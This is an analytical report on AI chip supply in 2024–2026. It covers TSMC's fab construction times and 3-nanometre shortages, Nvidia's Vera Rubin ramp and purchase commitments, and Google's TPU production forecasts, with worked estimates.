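TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would build a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, and start making 5-nanometre chips there in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, and the company soon narrowed its target to the first quarter of 2024. The first machines arrived in December 2022. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, postponed production to 2025, saying that Arizona had too few workers who knew how to install equipment in a chip factory. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions disputed Liu's explanation and said the company wanted an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour.

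TSMC beat the revised date and began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024. That was about three quarters later than the target it had set in 2021, and four and a half years after the announcement.

TSMC had been much faster in Tainan, southern Taiwan, where it built the first phase of Fab 18 for the same 5-nanometre generation.

| | Tainan, Fab 18 | Arizona, first fab |
|---|---|---|
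| Construction began | January 2018 | April 2021 |
| First machines | early 2019 | December 2022 |
| Volume production | second quarter of 2020 | fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Construction to volume | 27–29 months | 42–44 months |

Roughly half of the extra 15 months came before the machines arrived, during the pandemic and under permit rules that were new to TSMC. The other half came afterwards, which is more surprising because the Arizona engineers were copying a process that TSMC had run since 2020, while those in Tainan were starting up one that nobody had used in volume. That later delay fits Liu's account that installation was the problem. The process itself seems to have transferred well, since Wei said in January 2026 that defect density in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's.

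The second Arizona fab has taken even longer. TSMC started building it in late 2022 and planned to produce 3-nanometre chips there in 2026. In January 2024 Liu delayed this to 2027 or 2028, and said the choice of technology would depend on customers and on American subsidies. Demand then rose, and TSMC brought the date forward. It now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, more than four and a half years after construction began. Much of that time resulted from a business decision, so this fab's dates are weak evidence of how fast TSMC can build.

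TSMC can also build fabs quickly outside Taiwan. Its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in late 2024, although it makes older kinds of chip.

### What money can and cannot speed up

Builders first put up a very stable structure, because vibration blurs the patterns that the machines print. Then they fit the cleanroom, with its filtered air, and the pipes for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. A company can speed this work up a lot by paying crews to work around the clock, or by putting up the building before choosing the technology that will go inside. TSMC had already started its second Japanese fab in January 2026 but didn't choose 3 nanometres for it until April. Permits are harder to speed up with money, and the fourth Arizona fab was still waiting for its permits in January.

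The supply of machines is harder to speed up. The finest layers of a 3-nanometre chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes, and ASML has to take it apart for shipping and rebuild it in the customer's cleanroom.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many a fab needs. If a machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, it makes about 86,400 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can handle

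86,400 ÷ 20 = 4,320 wafers a month

so a fab with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month needs about seven. These inputs are round numbers, and real fabs differ. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, to all its customers together. TSMC needs them for its 2-nanometre fabs too, and Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron also buy them.

ASML cannot quickly make more EUV machines because it depends on specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss for the mirrors. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said ASML had just announced that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether TSMC's competitors might take the extra machines. TSMC isn't waiting for ASML's newest and most expensive machines, known as High-NA, because it doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030.

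Lithography was probably not the tightest limit on 3-nanometre production in 2026, because TSMC got much of that year's additional capacity by converting 5-nanometre lines, which already have EUV machines. Lithography is more likely to become the limit in 2027 and 2028, when many new fabs will need these machines at about the same time.

After installation, engineers have to raise the yield. An advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to go through a fab, so a team can complete only about three experiments a year if each depends on the finished result of the last. Engineers save time by running experiments in parallel and testing wafers partway through, but more spending can't cut a wafer's processing time to a week. TSMC saves the most time by copying a process it already understands. For a completely new node such as A14, Wei says it takes five to seven years to go from developing the technology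 to high-volume output.

### Why AI companies could get wafers in 2024 and 2025

AI designers were well placed to outbid other customers for logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up only about 13% of what the four largest American designers spent on components in 2025. If TSMC had charged them 15% more for wafers, their component costs would have risen by about 2%. Makers of phone and PC processors would have found the same increase much harder to absorb, because wafers account for a far larger share of their chips' cost.

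AI companies did not necessarily take wafers away from phone makers. TSMC does not auction its capacity, and Wei insists that it does not "play favorites" among customers. TSMC had enough capacity in 2025 for its smartphone revenue to grow by 11% while revenue from high-performance computing (HPC), which covers accelerators as well as processors for servers and PCs, grew by 48%.

Apple, the most demanding phone customer, moved its best chips to 3 nanometres in 2023, while Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell used versions of the 5-nanometre process. AI designers were therefore increasing production on a process that Apple was leaving and that had spare capacity after the 2022 glut.

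### How 3-nanometre wafers ran short

That separation ended when accelerators reached 3 nanometres. AMD's MI350, Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin all use the node, as many phones still do. AI agents have also increased demand for server processors, which use the same advanced nodes. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply between processors and accelerators. Some HBM stacks now need 3-nanometre wafers too, for their base dies. AI companies increasingly compete with one another for wafers, and sometimes with their own orders for other chips.

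TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target. In April 2026 it broke with that practice and announced three more 3-nanometre fabs, and in October it added a fourth.

| Fab | Volume production of 3-nanometre chips |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

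Until these factories open, TSMC has to increase output from its existing fabs. Its 3-nanometre capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and is expected to reach 180,000 by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). Capacity would therefore grow by 38% to 50% in 2026, compared with an expected 86% for CoWoS.

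Most of the increase came early. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, which was still short of demand. If both sets of figures are right, TSMC could add only 5,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in the second half of the year, probably because it had already made the easiest conversions.

Assuming wafers stayed a constant share of TSMC's total revenue, its revenue from 3-nanometre wafers rose by about 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while revenue from 5-nanometre wafers barely changed. Higher prices may account for some of the rise.

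Phone makers also have less capacity left that others could outbid them for. Smartphones fell from 32% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 21%, or about $9.8 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, quarterly HPC revenue grew by about $13 billion. Even if AI companies could take over every wafer that now goes into phones, the gain, measured by revenue, would be smaller than HPC's growth since the end of 2025.

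Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, although Amazon's Annapurna Labs had recently secured more 3-nanometre wafers. The shortage has also spread to a few old nodes. Data centres need large numbers of power-management chips, which are made on processes as old as 180 nanometres, and Wei said in July that these chips were in short supply.

How large is the gap? An analyst from Deutsche Bank told Wei in July that investors assumed demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked if the true figure was larger. Wei would say only that the gap was "very big". If demand is 40% above supply and grows by 30% a year, then to catch up in three years capacity must grow each year by a factor of

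1.3 × ∛1.4 ≈ 1.45

or 45% a year. TSMC managed about that rate for 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, but with conversions that it cannot repeat indefinitely. The company itself expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Across all its nodes, TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only mid-to-high single digits a year.

### What TSMC spends

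TSMC's capital spending covers fabs, packaging plants and equipment. The revenue figure for 2026 uses the company's latest forecast of 44% growth.

| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.5 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% |
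| 2026, planned | 60–64 | 176 | 34–36% |

TSMC plans to spend about 50% more in 2026 than in 2025, but this will not buy 50% more capacity than the 2025 spending did. Wei said equipment prices had risen, and capacity for each 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more to build at 2 nanometres than at 3.

TSMC may also struggle to spend the money on time. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needs to spend $19 billion to $23 billion in the last quarter to stay within its plan. The most it spent in any of the first three quarters was $15.7 billion. It still left the budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

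张 reports that nearly 20 TSMC plants are under construction around the world. Over the next few years, the company plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, but gave no schedule. It is also looking at sites in Texas. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect TSMC's capital spending in 2027 to be $75 billion on average, while UBS forecasts $90 billion.

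### Has TSMC been too cautious?

In January 2026 an analyst asked Wei whether AI demand was real. "I'm also very nervous about it," he replied, and said careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company. Before raising TSMC's spending plans, he spent three to four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them, and checked their finances.

The risk is that a fab costs almost as much idle as it does busy. Take a fab with $15 billion of machines, which the company writes off over five years, and a capacity of 360,000 wafers a year (the figures are invented). The machines cost $3 billion a year, or about $8,300 a wafer if the fab is full and $16,700 if it is half empty. If TSMC earns $15,000 on each wafer before paying for the machines, an extra unit of capacity is worth building only if the chance that customers will use it is above

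8,300 ÷ 15,000 ≈ 55%

A chip designer has more reason than TSMC to want the same fab built. If the designer gets 20 accelerators from each wafer and earns $10,000 on each accelerator, a missing wafer costs it $200,000, so it would want the capacity built even if the chance of using it were only about 4%. TSMC can therefore invest sensibly for its shareholders while its customers think it has built far too little. Customers could narrow this difference by paying for fabs in advance, as some have reportedly offered to do for SK Hynix.

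TSMC has also recently seen a boom end. In 2021 it announced a plan to invest $100 billion over three years, and it spent nearly that much, but some of its 7-nanometre lines were underused before the three years were over. Analysts have asked twice in 2026 for another three-year spending figure, and TSMC has declined both times.

Critics of TSMC can point to the table, which shows its investment falling from about half of its revenue to a third as AI demand took off. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, described this in April as a sign of success, saying that revenue should grow faster than capital spending "if we do our job right". TSMC's cash and marketable securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion in September 2026, in the middle of its largest expansion, so it did not hold back for lack of money. It also underestimated demand. In January it expected revenue to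 grow by close to 30% in 2026, well below its present forecast.

A factory's long life can also benefit TSMC. Huang said that the company's older nodes generally earn very high margins once it has written off their machines. A fab that stays busy for five years is therefore likely to be very profitable afterwards, even at lower prices.

A harsher version of the criticism is that TSMC benefits from the shortage. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly on its October earnings call. The company's gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. But if TSMC were keeping wafers scarce on purpose, it would probably charge much more for them. Memory makers have raised some prices several-fold, while 3-nanometre wafer prices were expected to rise by 15%.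 Wei says that a fourfold or fivefold increase would drive his customers out of business.

TSMC had good reason to limit its capital spending in 2023, when its revenue fell by 9% and it had idle production lines. Its slightly lower spending in 2024 is harder to defend, because by that summer Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue was two and a half times what it had been a year earlier. If TSMC had begun another 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan in January 2024 and built it as fast as the one in Tainan, the new fab could have reached volume production between April and June 2026. Memory and packaging were also short, so not all the extra wafers would have become accelerators, but there would have been more for server processors and phones.

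The shortage gives TSMC's customers a reason to use other foundries. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that orders were spilling over to them. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla buys chips from TSMC, has announced his own chip factory, called Terafab. Wei doubts that newcomers can catch up quickly, and quotes a customer who told him that choosing a foundry is not like "buying milk from 7-Eleven". By October, though, TSMC was in talks about using Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC would run the plant.

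## Nvidia's Vera Rubin: a fast ramp under shortage

Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell and Nvidia's first to need the scarce 3-nanometre wafers. It pairs a new GPU, Rubin, with a new server processor, Vera. Nvidia sells it mainly as a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Volume shipments began in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and the platform brought in about $20 billion that quarter, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell in its first. Nvidia calls this the fastest ramp in its history, which is true in dollars, but it probably shipped about as many GPUs as in Blackwell's first quarter, because it now earns far more from each one.

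### From tape-out to volume

On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in August 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said that all six of the platform's chips had taped out at TSMC, according to Wccftech. The company said on the same call that the chips were in the fab and due for volume production in 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI GPUs not delayed* reported that Nvidia denied a rumour that it was delaying Rubin to compete better with AMD's next accelerator.

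Nvidia shipped the first samples in late February 2026, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. That was about 26 weeks after the August 2025 call, within the 23 to 32 weeks an accelerator normally takes to go from blank wafer to finished product. Production shipments began in August 2026, a year after Huang announced the tape-out.

Nvidia's announcements in between were less informative. Nvidia (2026) said on 5 January that Rubin was "in full production", and repeated the phrase in March. By 31 May it was describing the platform as only "ramping into full production", with production shipments due in the autumn. In August it said the platform was "now in full production". If the January announcement meant that TSMC had just started the first production wafers, finished units would have been due between mid-June and mid-August. That fits what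 happened, but a buyer who took "full production" literally would have expected racks about seven months too early.

The date when customers received finished racks is less certain. Nvidia says volume shipments of the NVL72 began in its third quarter, which ran from late July to 25 October. However, TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reported on 29 October that the rack had only started shipping to customers the previous week. Both could be right if Nvidia was counting parts sold to server makers from August onwards and TecStudio was counting finished racks. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue also ran well ahead of finished racks.

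### Revenue, prices and units

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress forecast that Vera Rubin would provide about 20% of data-centre revenue in the next quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* converted that share to $20 billion, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that Vera Rubin generated that amount. Nvidia's total revenue was $7.8 billion above the midpoint of its forecast, so most of the excess came from other products.

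Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue, up from $89 billion the quarter before. Vera Rubin accounted for all of the growth, since revenue without it would have been about $88 billion. Blackwell sales seem to have held up well. The two generations use different process nodes, so they did not compete for the same wafers, though both needed CoWoS packaging.

The table compares the first quarter of each ramp. Revenue per gigawatt is Nvidia's estimate of what it can earn from equipping a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power.

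| | Blackwell, quarter to January 2025 | Vera Rubin, quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 11 | 20 |
| Share of data-centre revenue | 31% | 19% |
| Revenue per gigawatt, $ billion | 25 | 40 |
| Implied power, gigawatts | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Vera Rubin's revenue was 82% higher, but it would have filled only about 14% more data-centre capacity. The $40 billion per gigawatt is higher partly because it covers more kinds of equipment, including Vera processors and a separate accelerator for very fast responses, based on technology from the chip company Groq. Early customers may not have bought all of these. If they spent $30 billion per gigawatt, the first quarter's sales would come to 0.67 gigawatts.

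Nvidia has not published the number of GPUs. Kress said in August that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. At that density, $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment contains about 175,000 GPUs if customers buy everything, and 235,000 at the lower spending. Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold 201,000 Blackwell GPUs in late 2024 was probably too high. The Rubin figure could be well outside this range because the planned site may use later chips, but it is almost certainly far below the 5.7 million Rubin GPU shipments forecast for 2026 in TweakTown's article.

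Vera Rubin probably did ramp faster than Blackwell in computing power. Nvidia says that training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, takes a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. Companies choose flattering comparisons for such claims, but even a twofold advantage per GPU would put Vera Rubin clearly ahead.

Prices will matter more in 2027. In August Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028, and Nvidia has since raised that to about 75%. An analyst from Bernstein asked how much of the growth would come from higher prices, and Huang did not give a figure. As an extreme case, suppose Nvidia sold only Blackwell in fiscal 2027 and only Vera Rubin in fiscal 2028. Revenue per gigawatt would rise by 60%, so 75% more revenue would equip only

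1.75 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.09

or 9% more gigawatts. The real increase should be larger, because Nvidia is already selling some Vera Rubin this year. Still, forecasts of Nvidia's revenue are a poor guide to how many more accelerators there will be.

### Why it went more smoothly than Blackwell

Large cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). (Huang resigned in November, and Kress is now also interim chief executive.) The comparison probably starts when a rack is delivered, so it leaves out manufacturing, where Blackwell lost the most time. It may also cover only the first racks at each company. Halving the time is still plausible, because Nvidia changed much less with Vera Rubin.

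The Vera Rubin NVL72 is Nvidia's third generation of 72-GPU racks and uses a design called MGX that suppliers already knew. Huang said in August that Nvidia had to "reinvent the entire supply chain" and rework its software for the first generation. By May 2026, more than 350 factories in 30 countries were increasing production of Vera Rubin parts and systems. Many had already dealt with Blackwell's leaks, overheating and faulty connections.

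Nvidia also made the racks easier to build by eliminating the cables inside the trays, which it says makes assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster. Only some jobs will speed up that much, but removing cables also removes places where a connection can fail, which matters in a rack with well over a thousand links. In the hypothetical Blackwell example, where each of 1,296 links had a 0.1% chance of failing, only 27% of racks had every link working. Lowering the chance of failure to 0.01% would raise that share to 88%.

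Nvidia also bought parts early. Its inventory was $19.8 billion in October 2025, according to company figures reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. By July 2026 it was $32 billion, and Kress attributed the increase to preparations for Vera Rubin. Nvidia could therefore ship more in the first quarter than its suppliers were delivering, but only until it used up that stock.

The fast ramp was partly luck. If the February samples had revealed a fault in the transistors, corrected chips would have arrived between August and October at the earliest, and volume shipments would probably have slipped to the end of the year or later. Experience with racks helps a designer once the chips work, but does little to protect against a flaw in a new chip.

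### Slower memory and lower margins

In late October 2026 Nvidia changed the platform's published specifications, mostly for the worse. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) covers the change, and *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (TecStudio and PCWPlus) lists the old and new figures.

| | Before | After | Change |
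|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per GPU, TB/s | 22 | 19.2 | −13% |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU, TB/s | 3.6 | 3 | −17% |
| Memory bandwidth of the eight-GPU server, TB/s | 176 | 130 | −26% |
| Memory capacity of the eight-GPU server, TB | 2.3 | 2 | −13% |
| External network bandwidth of the 72-GPU rack, TB/s | 28.8 | 32.4 | +12.5% |

A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, each with 2,048 data lines. To reach 22 terabytes a second, each line must carry about 10.7 gigabits a second. The new figure requires only 9.4. In the eight-GPU server, the new total is about 16 terabytes a second per GPU, or 7.9 gigabits per line, just under the 8 gigabits in the HBM4 standard. Nvidia seems to be keeping the fastest memory for its racks and using ordinary HBM4 in the cheaper server.

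A lower speed requirement increases the supply of usable memory, because some stacks run faster than others. Suppose that 60% of a supplier's stacks can run at 10.7 gigabits per second and 85% can run at 9.4 (the percentages are invented). Accepting the lower speed gives Nvidia 42% more stacks from the same wafers, but it makes the GPU slower for some kinds of work. When a model generates text, the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. If that reading is the bottleneck, 13% less bandwidth means up to 13% less text in the same time.

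TecStudio reports that Nvidia told Wccftech the old figures were preliminary targets and the new ones reflect what the system can sustain in volume production. Nvidia added that outside benchmarks had used the production specifications all along, so their results still hold. But customers who planned their data centres around January's figures will still get less than they expected.

Memory supply explains only part of the change. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* had already reported that suppliers were struggling to reach 22 terabytes a second and that early shipments would be closer to 20. The same article says that in March 2025 Nvidia was aiming for only 13, so the final figure is 48% above the original plan. NVLink does not depend on HBM, so Nvidia presumably lowered NVLink's speed because of some limit in the chips, boards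 or connectors, and might have done so even if memory had been plentiful.

Expensive memory has also reduced Nvidia's profitability, though not by much so far. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October. In August Kress expected the margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 and then recover slightly as price increases took effect. Those increases will pass part of the cost of memory on to Nvidia's customers.

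### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. It has tested versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, and versions that use HBM4 instead of a newer type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so the memory for two Rubins would be enough for three of the smallest Rubin Ultras. Large models would then need more GPUs to fit in memory, which would offset some of the benefit of making more GPUs. Companies test many designs they never sell, so this report shows only that Nvidia is preparing for the memory shortage.

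Kyber is a denser rack that Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra, with upright trays. Press reports claim that Nvidia will delay it to 2028, but the company denies this. In November Kress said "our roadmap is on track".

Nvidia was right when it denied the earlier rumour about Rubin. But Kyber could be late even if Rubin Ultra ships on time in 2027, because Nvidia could put the new GPU into its existing type of rack first. It did something similar with the B300, when it kept an older circuit board because the new one was causing problems. A new rack also carries more risk than a new GPU in a familiar one, as the first Blackwell racks showed.

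### How purchase commitments work

In a purchase commitment, the buyer agrees to buy a certain quantity over a certain period, at a fixed price or within a price range, and may pay partly in advance. In return, the supplier reserves capacity. Most of the commitment does not appear as a debt on the buyer's balance sheet until the goods arrive, but the buyer may have to pay even if it no longer needs them.

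Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by the end of October 2026, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. A year earlier they were $50.3 billion. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $29 billion in the latest quarter and $15 billion a year earlier, so its commitments rose from about ten months' worth of purchases to more than three years' worth. If Nvidia keeps growing, it will use them up sooner. Kress said in August that the largest amounts fall in the first three years, and Kerravala reports that some agreements run to the end of the decade.

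Memory makes up a large part of Nvidia's commitments. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the memory commitments at $160 billion, more than six times what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia spent on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in all of 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Nvidia also buys ordinary memory for its processors, and memory prices have risen steeply.

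Shilov gives a larger total of $540 billion, which includes commitments to customers as well as suppliers. The extra $150 billion or so does not buy any chips. Much of it probably supports customers who want Nvidia's equipment but cannot easily borrow enough for it. Kress described several such arrangements in August. Nvidia promises some smaller cloud companies that it will pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it, which reassures lenders. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the revenue above a minimum. It has also secured a site in Portsmouth that OpenAI will use, and is backing the credit of another AI company for nearly two gigawatts of capacity.

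If AI companies cut their spending, Nvidia would have to meet both kinds of commitment at once, paying suppliers for parts it could not sell and covering payments for its customers. In fiscal 2023 it took $1.13 billion in charges for committed supplies it no longer needed, about 13% of the commitments outstanding a year earlier. The same share of $390 billion would be about $49 billion, which Nvidia could absorb, since its operating income was $77.5 billion in the latest quarter alone. A slump that also hit its customers could cost much more, although Kress argued in August that other customers could use the same equipment.

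### The agreement with Kinsus

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker. Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia at its Taoyuan site by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

The first new substrates will therefore arrive 7 to 13 months after the announcement, and the full increase after 19 to 22 months. Substrates are added late in packaging, so the full increase could reach finished accelerators a month or two later, around autumn 2028. By then, Nvidia plans to be selling Feynman. Kinsus may supply some substrates for Rubin Ultra before then, but the agreement will barely help supply the Vera Rubin racks that customers are waiting for now.

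The delay is striking because Nvidia describes the work as expanding existing factories, and because the substrates Kinsus is adding are relatively ordinary parts that cost far less than the logic dies or memory mounted on them. But a shortage of substrates stops accelerator production just as a shortage of memory does, so Nvidia has good reason to pay for more substrates than it expects to need.

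Nvidia announced other agreements on the same day, under which Samsung Electro-Mechanics will also add substrate capacity and the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL will expand advanced packaging for Nvidia's current and future products. Amkor and SPIL could relieve some of the pressure on TSMC's packaging lines if they can get the machines.

### New supply or a larger share of the old

A purchase commitment cannot increase a supplier's output in the same quarter if the supplier is already at full capacity. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month, of which Nvidia gets 60 and its rivals get 40. If Nvidia signs a contract for 80, its rivals are left with 20. But if the contract persuades the factory to expand to 130 units, Nvidia can have 90 and its rivals still get 40. If the factory expands to only 110 and Nvidia takes 90, its rivals are left with 20, even though the contract increased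 total supply.

The Kinsus agreement is closer to the second case. Substrate makers risk having idle machines if demand falls, and a multiyear contract with a large buyer removes much of that risk. Kinsus will probably build capacity that it would otherwise have built later or not at all. Nvidia's rivals may still lose some substrate supply, because Kinsus will need equipment, materials and engineers that another substrate maker might have used to supply those rivals.

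Memory contracts for 2027 mostly determine who gets the existing supply. Few large memory fabs will open before 2028, so the memory that Nvidia secures for 2027 is largely memory that other buyers would otherwise have bought. Contracts that run to 2029 or 2030 could lead to new fabs, but memory makers are so profitable now that they would probably build many of those fabs anyway. The contracts may matter more later, if prices fall and memory makers are tempted to stop building.

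Nvidia's size gives it an advantage in both cases. Few other chip designers could promise suppliers $390 billion, and a supplier choosing between customers will prefer one that can guarantee years of orders. Smaller designers may benefit if Nvidia's contracts help pay for factories that later have spare capacity, as TSMC's 5-nanometre lines did after 2022. But they will have to wait until Nvidia needs less.

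So far the contracts have not closed the gap between supply and demand. In August Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue could double in fiscal 2028, but supply allowed growth of only about 70%. If customers really want everything they ask for, Nvidia would meet 85% of demand at that growth rate, or 87.5% at the newer forecast of 75% growth. When asked which input was the tightest, Huang said only that "our entire supply chain is challenged". The Kinsus expansion comes too late to explain much of the higher forecast. The extra revenue must come mainly from earlier contracts, better yields or higher prices, though higher prices would not increase the number of accelerators.

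## Chips from Google, Microsoft and Huawei

Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators. Its biggest customers now design their own too, partly to avoid paying Nvidia's prices, and Chinese companies do so because the United States restricts what they can buy abroad. Google has made accelerators for about ten years, while Microsoft introduced its first in 2023. Both depend on the same factories as Nvidia. The Chinese company Huawei has lost legal access to TSMC and to foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it is a test of whether a new designer can add to the overall supply.

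### Google's TPU

Google announced its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in the spring of 2025 and opened it to customers seven months later.

- **April 2025:** Google published Ironwood's specifications, including 192 gigabytes of memory per chip.
- **July–September 2025:** Ironwood made up a small but significant share of TPU production, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- **6 November 2025:** Google made Ironwood generally available, according to SemiWiki's *All-hands meeting coinciding with GA of Ironwood release*.
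- **2026:** Production rose steeply, and Google began selling TPU systems for use in other companies' data centres.
- **September 2026:** Google was shortening the TPU cycle to six months, reported Lin (2026), in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*.

Epoch AI believes TPU ramps are much shorter than Nvidia's, though it relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. Nvidia usually sells two generations side by side for several quarters, whereas Google's suppliers tend to switch a production line from one TPU to the next almost at once, as they did in late 2024 when the v6e replaced the v5e. Until 2026 Google was the only direct buyer and wrote the software itself, which probably made these switches easier, but outside customers may want more time.

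Google's production ramps also look faster because it usually announces a TPU after production has started rising. Suppliers were making the v5e in meaningful numbers several months before Google previewed it in August 2023. Nvidia, by contrast, announced Blackwell long before it could ship any.

An accelerator spends 23 to 32 weeks in production, so on a six-month cycle the wafers for one TPU must already be in the fab when the previous one reaches customers. Two overlapping design teams could keep up that pace, and Google already makes larger TPUs for training models and cheaper ones for running them. But if one chip turned out to have a serious flaw, the next might already contain it.

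Google decides the overall design of its TPUs, and Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC. Google has also brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. Peddie reports in *Ironwood chetyorka* that MediaTek handles the circuits that move data in and out of the chip and coordinates manufacturing with TSMC, while Broadcom develops the high-performance cores. Liu (2026) reports in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* that the tenth-generation TPU will have several design partners.

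More partners give Google more engineers and a better bargaining position. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom keeps roughly 60% of what Google pays for a TPU as gross profit, which leaves Google ample room to negotiate a lower price. Adding partners does not increase the number of wafers TSMC can produce, but MediaTek might bring Google a few extra wafers, because it already buys 3-nanometre wafers for phone chips and could ask TSMC to use some of them for TPUs instead.

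### How many TPUs?

Google does not publish production figures. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, up from $7 billion to $7.5 billion in 2024. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion would buy about 2.9 million small v6e chips or 1 million Ironwood chips. The forecasts below are in millions of chips.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* | about 4 | 5 | 7 |
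| The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* | 4.3 | 10 | more than 35 |
| Fubon, a Taiwanese financial company | – | – | 12–15 |

Fubon's figure comes from TechSpot and covers only the ninth generation.

The forecasts for 2026 are close together, but those for 2028 differ by a factor of five. The highest is very hard to believe. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article, calculate that about 109,000 3-nanometre wafers would make 1.5 million Ironwoods, or nearly 14 per wafer. At that rate, 35 million TPUs would need

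35,000,000 ÷ 13.7 ≈ 2.55 million wafers

which is slightly more than TSMC's entire 3-nanometre capacity for a year, at the 210,000 wafers a month expected by mid-2027. Some of those TPUs could use other nodes or another foundry, but the ninth generation will have four computing dies per chip, so each one may well need more silicon than an Ironwood.

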